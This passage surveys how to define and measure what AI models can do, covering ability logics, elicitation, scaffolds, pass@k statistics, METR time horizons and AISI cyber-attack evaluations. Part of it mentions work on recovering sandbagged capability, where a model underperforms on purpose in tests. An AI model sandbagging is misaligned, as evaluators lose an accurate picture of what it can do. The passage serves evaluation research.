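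We can treat an uncertain outcome as a hidden fact by supposing that the environment follows a fixed rule that the agent doesn't know. A strategy that forces a goal has to work against every such rule, just as the strategy in *Can* has to work in every situation that the agent considers possible. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* takes a similar approach, in which a robot that tries to advance by a distance x advances by some distance y close to x, but doesn't know the value of y.

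The woodcutter's case shows why the list of possible rules matters. If the robot at the door knew that the door would open after some fixed number of pushes, it would be in the same position as the woodcutter and could get in by pushing until the door opened. But under De Giacomo and Lespérance's definition, it can't force its way in because their list of responses includes a door that never opens.

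The game logics already contain both kinds of uncertainty. A uniform strategy has to succeed from every state the agent can't rule out, and against every response by the other players. In the situation calculus, Banihashemi and colleagues cite work on strategies for games in which players have incomplete information and move at the same time. A definition that combined the two accounts directly would require a single strategy that the agent knows will lead it to the goal, whatever the hidden facts and responses are. The agent would also always have to know the strategy's next action.

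An agent can also lose knowledge by taking an action whose outcome is uncertain. *Knowledge And The Action Description Language A* models this loss with nondeterministic actions. For example, an agent that has seen a coin land heads no longer knows which side is up after tossing it again without looking. An action can therefore make an agent unable to achieve a goal even if it removes no route to that goal.

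### Is knowledge part of ability?

One could reply that ability is an objective fact and that knowledge is a separate question. The man at the shooting gallery has a gun, a good aim and a duck in range on the left. If a friend tells him to shoot left, he gains information but doesn't seem to gain any skill. If success proves ability, an agent that picks a door at random and finds the treasure was able to reach it. On this view, the man can hit the duck but doesn't know how.

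This reply is less convincing for the vault. The robber is physically able to press any key, and once the guard has set the code, one of those keys would open the vault. If ability depended only on which strategies exist, anyone who could press a key would be able to open any safe with a code. A bank manager would not use "can" that way. A defender of the objective view could answer that codes protect money by keeping robbers ignorant, not by making them unable to open the safe, but we would then need another word for what the bank wants to know.

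Part of this disagreement is about words. The four levels of ability describe every case fully, and people can agree on all of them while disagreeing about which level to call "can". But even the objective view should require a uniform strategy. Before the guard sets the code, no advice could help the robber, because he won't be able to see which code the guard has chosen. What he can perceive limits what he can do, just as the length of his arm does. Even if he knew about a strategy that depends on differences he can't see, he couldn't follow it.

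The knowledge view also has a difficulty, because in the logics described here an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. If White has a winning strategy in chess, it follows from the rules, so any player who knows the rules can win as White by the definition of *Can*. Yet no human player could find such a strategy. The player lacks the ability to work out what to do, which is McCarthy and Hayes's third sense. Jamroga notes that the logics he presents can't express this sense because they don't include a problem-solving procedure.

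The right standard therefore depends on who can supply the missing information. If Anna knows where the ramp is and can tell the robot, she needs to know only whether it could follow her instructions. If the robot will be on its own, it must also be able to find out where the ramp is within the computing time it has. This second requirement is harder to check for a trained network, which may have no explicit record of what it considers possible.

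## What it means for a trained model to be able to do something

Under the formal definitions, an agent can achieve a goal if some strategy would achieve it. But a trained network already has a policy, and nobody chooses a new one each time it acts. Suppose a network controls the robot at the door, without the ramp. When it receives the instruction "get inside", it pushes until the door opens. With five moves, it gets in with probability 0.672. Pushing four times and then jumping would succeed with probability 0.959, but this network doesn't do that. If we hold the network, the instruction and the situation fixed, the network has only one possible policy, so it can do only what that policy does.

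People who ask what a model can do usually want to know more than this. The same network might jump on its last move if the instruction mentioned the deadline, so when we say a model can do something, we have to let some condition vary. For trained models, that condition is usually the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training and computing budget that people use to bring out what the model can do.

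### Succeeding if it tried

According to one philosophical account of human ability, what a person can do depends on what she would do if she tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this account to trained models. Their main examples are large language models, which take text as a list of word pieces, called tokens, and score each possible next token. A sampling procedure then uses the scores to generate text.

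To test whether a model can add two-digit numbers, an evaluator needs pairs of numbers, which Harding and Sharadin call queries, and a rule for which answers are correct. A prompting strategy turns each query into an input, such as "What is 23 + 34?" The prompting strategy and the sampling procedure are background conditions of the test.

Harding and Sharadin first consider a simpler definition, which they think most researchers have in mind: a model can do something if and only if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. Without the reliability requirement, a program that picks every token at random would count as able to write any text, since it could produce any text by luck, when in fact it has very few abilities.

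The simpler definition also separates competence from performance. An expert who can recognise forged Ming vases keeps this competence in a badly lit room, although he may perform poorly there. Similarly, a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another, so failure under one set of conditions doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

But reliable success can also be a coincidence. The expert may have memorised the vases in the test, or he may be sorting them by condition when the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Likewise, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding the numbers. Harding and Sharadin report two real cases. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of logical inference largely through shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Kıcıman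 and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition about trying:

*A model can do φ if and only if there are background conditions under which, across queries for φ, it reliably succeeds whenever aiming at φ is the best explanation of its output.*

They use "trying" as a short name for the last clause and don't claim that models have intentions.

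### Testing whether a model is trying

Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test. An output counts as an attempt at a task if it changes when we change something relevant to the task and stays the same when we change something irrelevant. If a model is adding 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, while replacing "+" with "plus" should not. The model that has to output 57 fails the first part, because it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34. A model that has to output a random number between 50 and 60 may also answer 57, but it fails the second part because its answer will probably change when we reword the question.

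Their procedure for evaluating a model then has three steps:

1. Decide what counts as success and generate many queries.
2. Run the queries under several sets of background conditions, and discard every output that fails a test for trying that the evaluator chose in advance.
3. Conclude that the model has the ability if, under at least one of these sets of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the outputs that remain.

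Harding and Sharadin don't give a number for "reliably", because the right threshold depends on the ability. A single success at producing hate speech may be enough to cause concern. They consider success across many different queries better evidence than a few selected examples. Evidence from inside the network can matter too, because two abilities may produce the same behaviour in every test.

The analysis helps explain what different interventions do. Worked examples in a prompt can get a model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Developers also train models on human preferences to make the models refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly makes models less likely to try, without removing the ability, since other prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back.

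But if the training worked perfectly, the model would never try to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. It might still be true that it would succeed if it tried, just as the man with a phobia of red sweets would take one if he tried. Harding and Sharadin prefer to say that such a model has lost the ability. They mention the same fix that Mandelkern and colleagues used for people, which requires some practically available action that would lead to success. For a language model, they suggest measuring how available an action is by the probability that the model produces text that counts as performing it.

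Another difficulty is that discarding outputs can inflate a model's success rate. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 sums correctly however we word them, and gives a different wrong answer to each of the other 40 whenever we change the wording. The 40 wrong answers fail the test for trying. If we discard them, the model's success rate rises from 60 to 100 per cent. Harding and Sharadin warn that a result is less reliable when the model tried on few queries. Evaluators should therefore report how many outputs they discarded, as well as the success rate on the rest.

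### Best conditions and typical conditions

Evaluation researchers have adopted parts of this account. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, use Harding and Sharadin's distinction between the system under test and its background conditions. They ask evaluators to record, among other things, the model's version, settings, tools and computing budget. Their framework describes how evaluations work and doesn't depend on the analysis of trying.

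Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, start instead from the statistics of human testing. They argue that any use of a score as evidence of capability assumes some theory of what capability is. Most evaluations average the answers, which treats each score as a true value plus random error that cancels out over many questions. But a model's errors also depend systematically on the wording, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. If a certain wording lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points on every question, testing a thousand questions in that wording gives a precise figure that is ten points too low.

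Another theory they describe treats capability as a set of skills that a test-taker either has or lacks. For example, answering "3 + 4 − 1" requires both addition and subtraction. Someone with both skills may still slip, and someone without them may guess correctly. The theory therefore allows for the same gaps between competence and performance that concern Harding and Sharadin. But it estimates how often slips and guesses occur, whereas Harding and Sharadin try to identify and discard the individual outputs that weren't attempts.

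The two approaches can also give different results for the same model. In Jo and Wilson's worked example, the effects of wording average out to zero over all natural ways to phrase a question, so the model's ability is its average performance across those phrasings. Harding and Sharadin look for the conditions under which the model does best. If a model succeeds 90 per cent of the time with one wording and 30 per cent with another, and the two are equally common, its average is 60 per cent and its best is 90. The average is more useful for predicting what ordinary users will get, while the best is more useful for predicting what a determined user could get.

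*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks. It separately measures propensities, which are what a model tends to do. Harding and Sharadin similarly recommend reporting how often a model tries. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), inferring a hidden property from a high score also requires a theory of the property and test data that represent what the theory links to the property.

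### A general form for claims of ability

We can write most of these claims in one form. Let us start with the probability that a model succeeds on one task with one elicitation, which tells us only what the model does. To get a claim of ability, we let the elicitation vary within a stated class E, require a probability of at least p, and state the set of tasks T:

*A model can do the tasks in T, relative to E and p, if and only if there is some elicitation e in E such that, for every task t in T, the model succeeds on t with probability at least p when we use e.*

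The threshold excludes lucky guesses. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also uses a threshold for this purpose, and distinguishes tasks that a model solves reliably within a computing budget from those it almost never solves, with uncertain tasks in between.

Requiring the model to meet the threshold on every task is strict. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) use average success instead. But an average of 0.9 may mean that the model solves every task 90% of the time, or that it always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Anyone who relies on the model for a particular task needs to know which of these is true.

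The order of "some elicitation" and "every task" also matters. Suppose the ramp is on the left or the right of the door and the robot can't see which. If we may choose a new instruction for each case, we can tell the robot which way to go, and it will always get in. This would show that it can follow directions, but not that it can find the ramp. The definition therefore requires one elicitation for all the tasks, much as game logicians require a uniform strategy.

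### When the class is too narrow or too wide

If E contains only one plain prompt, we may miss an ability that a small change would reveal. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) tested whether language models ask a question when a user's request is too vague. With the plain prompt, Qwen3.5-27B asked one in only 1.6 per cent of cases where the user's intention was unclear. Adding a single prompt that encouraged asking raised this to 38.4 per cent, and raised the rate for requests that were vague in every respect from 2.0 to 47.2 per cent. The researchers conclude that training had suppressed the ability but not removed it.

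Even 47.2 per cent is below a threshold of one half, so whether the model "can" ask still depends on p. Being able to ask questions also differs from being able to ask useful ones. The researchers found that the prompt could change when the model asked, but they gave the model no guidance on how to get more information from each question.

A model may also perform below its ability in tests because of its instructions or its training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tries to recover the missing performance by changing the network itself.

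But if E is too wide, almost any model counts as able to do almost anything. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from queries to inputs, so one strategy could add the numbers in each query and put the answer in the prompt. For 23 + 34, the model would receive "The answer is 57. What is 23 + 34?" This single elicitation works for all the addition tasks, but the model only has to copy the answer.

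Harding and Sharadin's test for trying detects a model that copies the answer from its prompt only if the evaluator applies the test carefully. If she changes 23 to 24 in the finished prompt but leaves the answer, 57, the model will still answer 57 and fail the test. But if she changes the query and runs the prompting strategy again, the new prompt will contain 58, and the model will answer 58, just as a model that adds would. The class E should therefore exclude any prompt written by a person or program that used the answer.

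*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) limits the help differently. It defines capability by what a system can reach within limits on its work and on its input, and counts help in the input separately, as assistance. A limit on input length is useful when T is large, because a few pages can hold the answers to a hundred questions but not the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers.

Tools and feedback can also supply answers. Suppose a model takes a multiple-choice test with four options per question and may keep answering each question until the evaluator marks its answer correct. It can get every question right within four attempts, even if it knows nothing about the subject.

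Further training makes E wider still. With enough training, even a network with random weights could learn the task, so success after long training is weak evidence of what the original model could do. Harding and Sharadin treat the trained version as a new model. But if a model learns a task with very little computation compared with its original training, they take this as indirect evidence that it already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

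### The weights and the system around them

Claims about "the model" can refer to the trained weights alone or to a whole system that also includes tools, memory, filters and a budget. A system with a calculator may multiply twenty-digit numbers perfectly even if its weights contribute only the ability to call the calculator.

Harding and Sharadin take a language model to be the function that its weights and architecture compute. They treat everything else, including the sampling procedure, as background conditions, because evaluators often vary these conditions. They regard this division as a convention. Anything that stays the same in all evaluations could count as part of the model, and a complicated enough arrangement of several model calls could count as a new model.

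Suppose a company puts a filter on its model that blocks every harmful answer before it reaches users. The system can't give users harmful answers, but the weights have the same general ability as before, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the filter. So a company that only offers a chatbot can test the system as its users will use it, but a company that publishes its weights has to consider what others could do with different prompts, tools and training.

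What a model can do is also distinct from what users can do with it. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that can't create it by itself.

### How much the scaffold matters

A scaffold is the program around a model that organises its work, e.g. by asking it for a plan, running its commands and returning the results. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much the choice of scaffold changes results. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants whose tasks involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, and planned three attempts at each question for every combination of five models and three scaffolds:

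- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the model plays three roles: planning the task, carrying out the parts, and reviewing progress.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh session.

Starace preregistered his hypotheses. For each model, the table shows the percentage-point difference in accuracy between the best and worst scaffolds on the harder questions, counting every unfinished run as wrong.

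| Model | Difference between scaffolds |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 |

A software fault cut short many of the Claude runs, mainly those using the two more structured scaffolds. When Starace excluded the affected runs, the difference rose to 22 points for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than the other two Claude models did, although Starace had expected the most capable models to depend less on their scaffold. So we can't assume that elicitation will matter less as models improve.

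ReAct came with different tools from the other scaffolds, which may explain part of its disadvantage. All the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the differences might be smaller or larger in ordinary use. The answers to the questions are also public, and the models could search the web, so some runs may have found an answer instead of working it out. Still, a 28-point difference is large enough that a model's score with one scaffold is a poor estimate of what it can do with a better one.

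What a model can do also depends on its computing budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, models could use 5 million tokens per run instead of the usual 64,000. They could also submit up to 999 answers. In one condition the feedback confirmed only that an answer had been saved, and in the other it showed whether the answer was correct.

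Larger budgets substantially improved results in several fields, including mathematics and cybersecurity, and newer models usually reached higher scores with them. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore increasingly understate what new models can do. Feedback on whether an answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on a programming benchmark, where it could guide the search. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so models couldn't succeed by trying every option. But the feedback still told models when to stop, which many real users can't do.

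McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a function of the computing budget, not as a single number. The budget may determine which of two models does better, just as the deadline determined whether pushing or jumping was better for the robot.

### Comparing a policy with the best one

Another approach compares a policy's performance with that of the best possible policy, as Richens and colleagues do with their failure rate δ. With five moves, the network that only pushes is about 70 per cent as likely to succeed as the best policy, so its δ is at least 0.3.

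This distinguishes a poor policy from a hard task. If the best achievable chance of success is 0.01, a perfect policy has a δ of 0 but almost always fails. The policy is fully competent, yet most people wouldn't say it is able to achieve the goal. An agent succeeds with probability at least p if the best achievable chance is at least p/(1 − δ), which is about 0.947 when p = 0.9 and δ = 0.05.

To use this measure, we must know the best achievable chance. We can calculate that for a small model like the robot's, but not for a task such as repairing a large program. The measure also doesn't remove the need for elicitation. In the theory, an agent receives each goal as an exact formula, but a language model receives it in words, and its success may depend on the wording. We would therefore still have to state E before measuring δ.

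### What a capable policy reveals about its environment

Richens and colleagues use this measure to prove that a sufficiently capable policy contains a model of its environment. They make the following assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities don't change over time.
- Every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy that depends on its history and its goal.
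- Its failure rate is at most δ for all goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence, or of a choice between such sequences.

They call n the depth of the goals. By a world model, they mean an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. For n above 1, they prove that we can calculate such an estimate from the policy alone, and that if the true probability is P, the estimate is off by at most

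*√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).*

In the proof, we give the agent goals with two incompatible alternatives. The agent's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing, and because the agent is competent, its choice is evidence about which is more likely to succeed.

For example, suppose we add a ladder to the robot's pit and let it leave the room again, so that every state can be reached from every other. We want to find out how often the door opens. We ask the robot to make the door open either at most k times or more than k times in the next 20 pushes, and let it choose which. The two alternatives begin with different actions, so we can see which one it has chosen. If the door opens with probability 0.2, the chance of at most three openings is 0.41 and the chance of at most four is 0.63. The best policy therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k rises from 3 to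 4. From this switch we can infer, without seeing any pushes, that the door opens about four times in 20.

The table shows the largest possible error for a door that opens with probability 0.2.

| Depth of goals | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.025 |

Even an agent with only half the best achievable chance of success must contain an accurate model if it has that chance for long enough sequences of goals. But the theorem allows large relative errors for rare events. If an action leads to disaster with probability 0.001, the estimate in an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 100 could be off by almost 0.005, nearly five times the true probability. So an agent can be very competent by this measure and still contain no information about some rare dangers.

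A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate results. Even if such an agent is perfect, its policy puts no useful limits on any of the probabilities. Suppose a robot can make only one move and chooses to jump rather than push. We learn that jumping is at least as likely to succeed as pushing, but either chance could still be anything from 0 to 1. So we can't use the theorem to infer that a system has a world model from its success on one-step tasks alone.

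The main theorem's assumption about δ is hard to satisfy, because an agent that always fails at even one goal has a δ of 1. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer sequences of goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough, although an environment with 20 states is very small. The proof uses only a small set of suitable goals, not every goal up to depth n.

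### Whether the policy holds knowledge

Later researchers sometimes state the result more broadly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. This is true of agents that meet the assumptions, including that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, but a language model that works on a computer or talks to a customer rarely does. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden facts to be equally flexible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims that the result extends to agents that see only part of their environment.

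The theorem supports one claim about knowledge: the policy contains information about the environment, which an outsider can extract by offering the agent enough goals. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. In the robot example, we needed a series of carefully chosen goals and some arithmetic to get the figure 0.2. The robot might be unable to do the same calculation, or to report the figure if asked.

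So the theorem doesn't show that a capable agent knows which strategy will work. Accounts of ability with hidden information require this knowledge, but they were meant for agents that have yet to choose a strategy. A trained policy that reliably chooses the right action doesn't first have to identify a strategy, any more than a good cyclist has to know the equations of balance. Knowledge matters more when we want the model to do something new with its information, such as explain the route to someone else or notice that the door has changed. We would have to test each of these abilities separately, with its own tasks, threshold and class of elicitations.

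## How many successes in tests support a claim of ability

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network with no active defenders. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours, and the model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had completed the whole attack. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

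Whether we should say the model can take over this network depends on how often it has to succeed, and on what we can infer from ten attempts about how often it would succeed.

### What ten attempts show

Suppose the attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p. After 3 successes in 10, our best estimate of p is 30 per cent, but quite different values could easily have produced the same result. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the range of values that fit the result reasonably well, is about 7 to 65 per cent. If p were at the lower end, a model would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding three or more times, and at the upper end it would have the same chance of succeeding three or fewer times. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26 to 88 per cent.

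| Claim about this attack | After 3 of 10 | After 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Success is possible | true | true |
| p is at least 0.05 | supported | supported |
| p is at least 0.25 | open | supported |
| p is at least 0.5 | open | open |
| p is at least 0.9 | rejected | rejected |
| The model always succeeds | false | false |

If ability requires only that success be possible, one success would have been enough to show it. If it requires a guarantee, one failure shows that the model's policy doesn't guarantee success, although another strategy might. With a threshold of 0.5 for the probability of success, ten attempts aren't enough to decide whether either checkpoint has the ability.

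On Boylan's account, the model was able to take over the network in the three attempts where it did, but it is indeterminate whether it can on the next one. Mandelkern would presumably put the chance that it can at around 30 per cent. Those who think that ability requires control would require the model to succeed more reliably, but they don't say how reliably. We can't tell from the number of successes whether the model is making its best effort, since a best-effort strategy may fail most of the time.

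The two results are also weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. If both had the same chance of success, near one half, they would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. AISI's other evidence is that the newer checkpoint completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had been unable to complete it.

Like the robot that had to jump into ten rooms in a row, a model needs a very high chance of success on each step to be likely to complete a long task. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and one failed step ended the attempt, a 96.3 per cent chance of success on each step would give a 30 per cent chance overall, and a 98.4 per cent chance would give 60 per cent.

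### One success in ten attempts, or ten

A model with a 0.3 chance on each independent attempt has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Its chance of succeeding in all ten is about 6 in a million. Evaluators have a name for each of these measures:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

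With independent attempts and the same p each time,

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.*

| Chance per attempt | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 52% | 3 in a trillion |
| 0.3 | 97% | 6 in a million |
| 0.65 | over 99.99% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | almost 100% | 35% |
| 0.99 | almost 100% | 90% |

The first and third rows are roughly the ends of the interval for 3 successes in 10. So AISI's first result shows that ten successes in a row can't be relied on, but the chance of at least one success in ten further attempts could be from about 50% to nearly 100%.

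pass@k is the right measure when failures cost little and someone can recognise a success. A programmer can ask a model for ten versions of a function, run her tests on all of them and keep one that passes. If she had no tests, she would have several wrong versions and perhaps a right one, with no way to tell them apart. pass^k is the right measure when a failure can't be undone, or when people will use every result without checking it. The robot at the door can push again after a failed push, but it can't jump again from the pit.

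Both formulas can give wrong results if the attempts affect one another. AISI's simulation had no penalty for actions that would trigger a security alert. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the owner, who could then fix the weakness the next attempt needed. An attacker with a 30 per cent chance of succeeding on the first attempt would then have less than a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

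The formulas also don't apply to a success rate averaged over different tasks. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each task, its average pass@10 is 99.9 per cent and its average pass^10 is 0.1 per cent. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both are 50 per cent, because repeating a task doesn't change the result.

Real models fall between these cases. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes how consistently GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, completed software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each task in the last group, its average pass@6 across all the tasks would be about 66 per cent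 and its average pass^6 about 34 per cent. If it had an even chance on every task, these figures would be 98 and 2 per cent.

A claim that a model succeeds at a task every time has weak support if the model was run only a few times. METR now runs a model six times on each task. A model with a 0.9 chance of success on a task would succeed in all six runs about half the time, so a model would probably fail occasionally on some of the tasks it appears to have mastered.

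AISI's results in 2026 also show that one model can be consistent on some tasks and erratic on others. AISI's narrower set of cybersecurity tasks includes six that it estimates would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview succeeded on all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. With the same limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five, and it succeeded every time on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. But GPT-5.5 completed the 20-hour network attack in only 3 of 10 attempts, although it could use far more tokens.

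### How many attempts a threshold needs

If we require a given chance of success, we can calculate how many attempts would support the claim that a model meets it. Suppose we require a chance of 0.9. A model whose chance was exactly 0.9 would succeed 29 times in a row slightly less than 5 per cent of the time, so 29 successes without a failure are good evidence, at the usual 95 per cent level, that a model's chance is higher than 0.9. If there is one failure, we need 46 attempts in total for the same level of evidence.

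| Threshold | Attempts needed with no failures | Attempts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |

The number of attempts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the failure rate we are willing to accept, so demonstrating high reliability takes a lot of compute. If each attempt used 100 million tokens, as AISI's network attacks could, 299 attempts would use about 30 billion.

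Reporting the best result from several elicitations can also overstate a model's chance of success. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, ten times each, and the model's true chance of success is 0.3 with all of them. The chance that at least one prompt will produce six or more successes by luck is 62 per cent. A claim of ability requires only that some elicitation work, so looking for a good one is legitimate, but the evaluator then has to test the chosen prompt again on new attempts. METR similarly chooses the scaffold and makes adjustments on a small set of development tasks, then measures the model on a larger, separate set.

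### METR's time horizon

METR combines a few runs on each of many tasks, whereas hundreds of runs on one task would measure a model's ability on that task only. *Task-Completion Time Horizons* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is how long a human expert takes, not how long the model works. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

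METR obtains the figure in three steps:

1. It pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
2. It runs the model on each task and scores the results, mostly by automatic checks.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of that time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. We can write it as

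*P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),*

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. To find the 80% horizon, we look for the shorter length at which the same curve gives a chance of 0.8.

The length of task an agent can be said to complete depends heavily on the required success rate. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. One person may therefore say that it "can do" five-hour software tasks and another that it can do half-hour tasks, with both relying on the same curve. These two horizons imply that β is about 0.58. Extrapolating the curve gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds.

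We shouldn't take the last two figures seriously. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at lower reliability. This may be right, but there could still be a very large and lasting gap between what a model can do half the time and what it can do almost always.

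The estimated horizon also depends on the tasks used. When METR (2026) measured the same models again on a larger set of tasks in January, its estimates rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and 11 per cent for Opus 4.5, but fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4.

Estimates become much less precise when a model solves nearly every task. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that it was hard to put an upper limit on the model's horizon because it solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

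A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, adds that only 14 tasks fell within the range that mattered for the models of its time, so one or two more successes could lengthen a model's horizon significantly. Another, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, criticizes the intervals for overlapping even when models have obviously different abilities. The overlap is a good reason not to compare models by eye on the chart, but the data may still separate them. METR's intervals include the uncertainty that comes from which tasks happened to be chosen. Two models that attempt the same tasks share most of that uncertainty, so comparing them task by task could reveal a difference that their separate intervals hide.

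AISI had the same trouble with its cybersecurity tasks, the longest of which takes 12 hours. Without a token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. AISI estimates 80% horizons with models limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, and it put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the resulting figures understate what the models can do.

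### Longer tasks and messier ones

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press account that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

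The models did much worse on tasks where success requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

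In OpenAI's own research work, too, agents succeed less than half the time on tasks far shorter than a working week. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of agents working alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If we set the threshold for ability at one half, we would say that these agents can monitor a training run but can't launch one.

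Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as evidence that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. He points out that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from the chart had implied. But the two sets of figures are compatible, because they cover different kinds of task. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas a researcher's task may depend on last week's conversation and have no agreed test of success. A model can have a horizon of a week on METR's kind of task and less than four hours on the researcher's kind. Naam's criticism does apply to anyone who doesn't specify the tasks and says simply that AI can do a week's work.

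Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways in which the original tasks differ from ordinary work, one of which is that very few of them punish mistakes. A model can make an error, notice it and start again within the same run, so a success may come after several failed attempts. Such a success is weak evidence of ability at work such as deleting records or sending payments, where a single wrong step can count as failure.

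### Whether cheating counts as success

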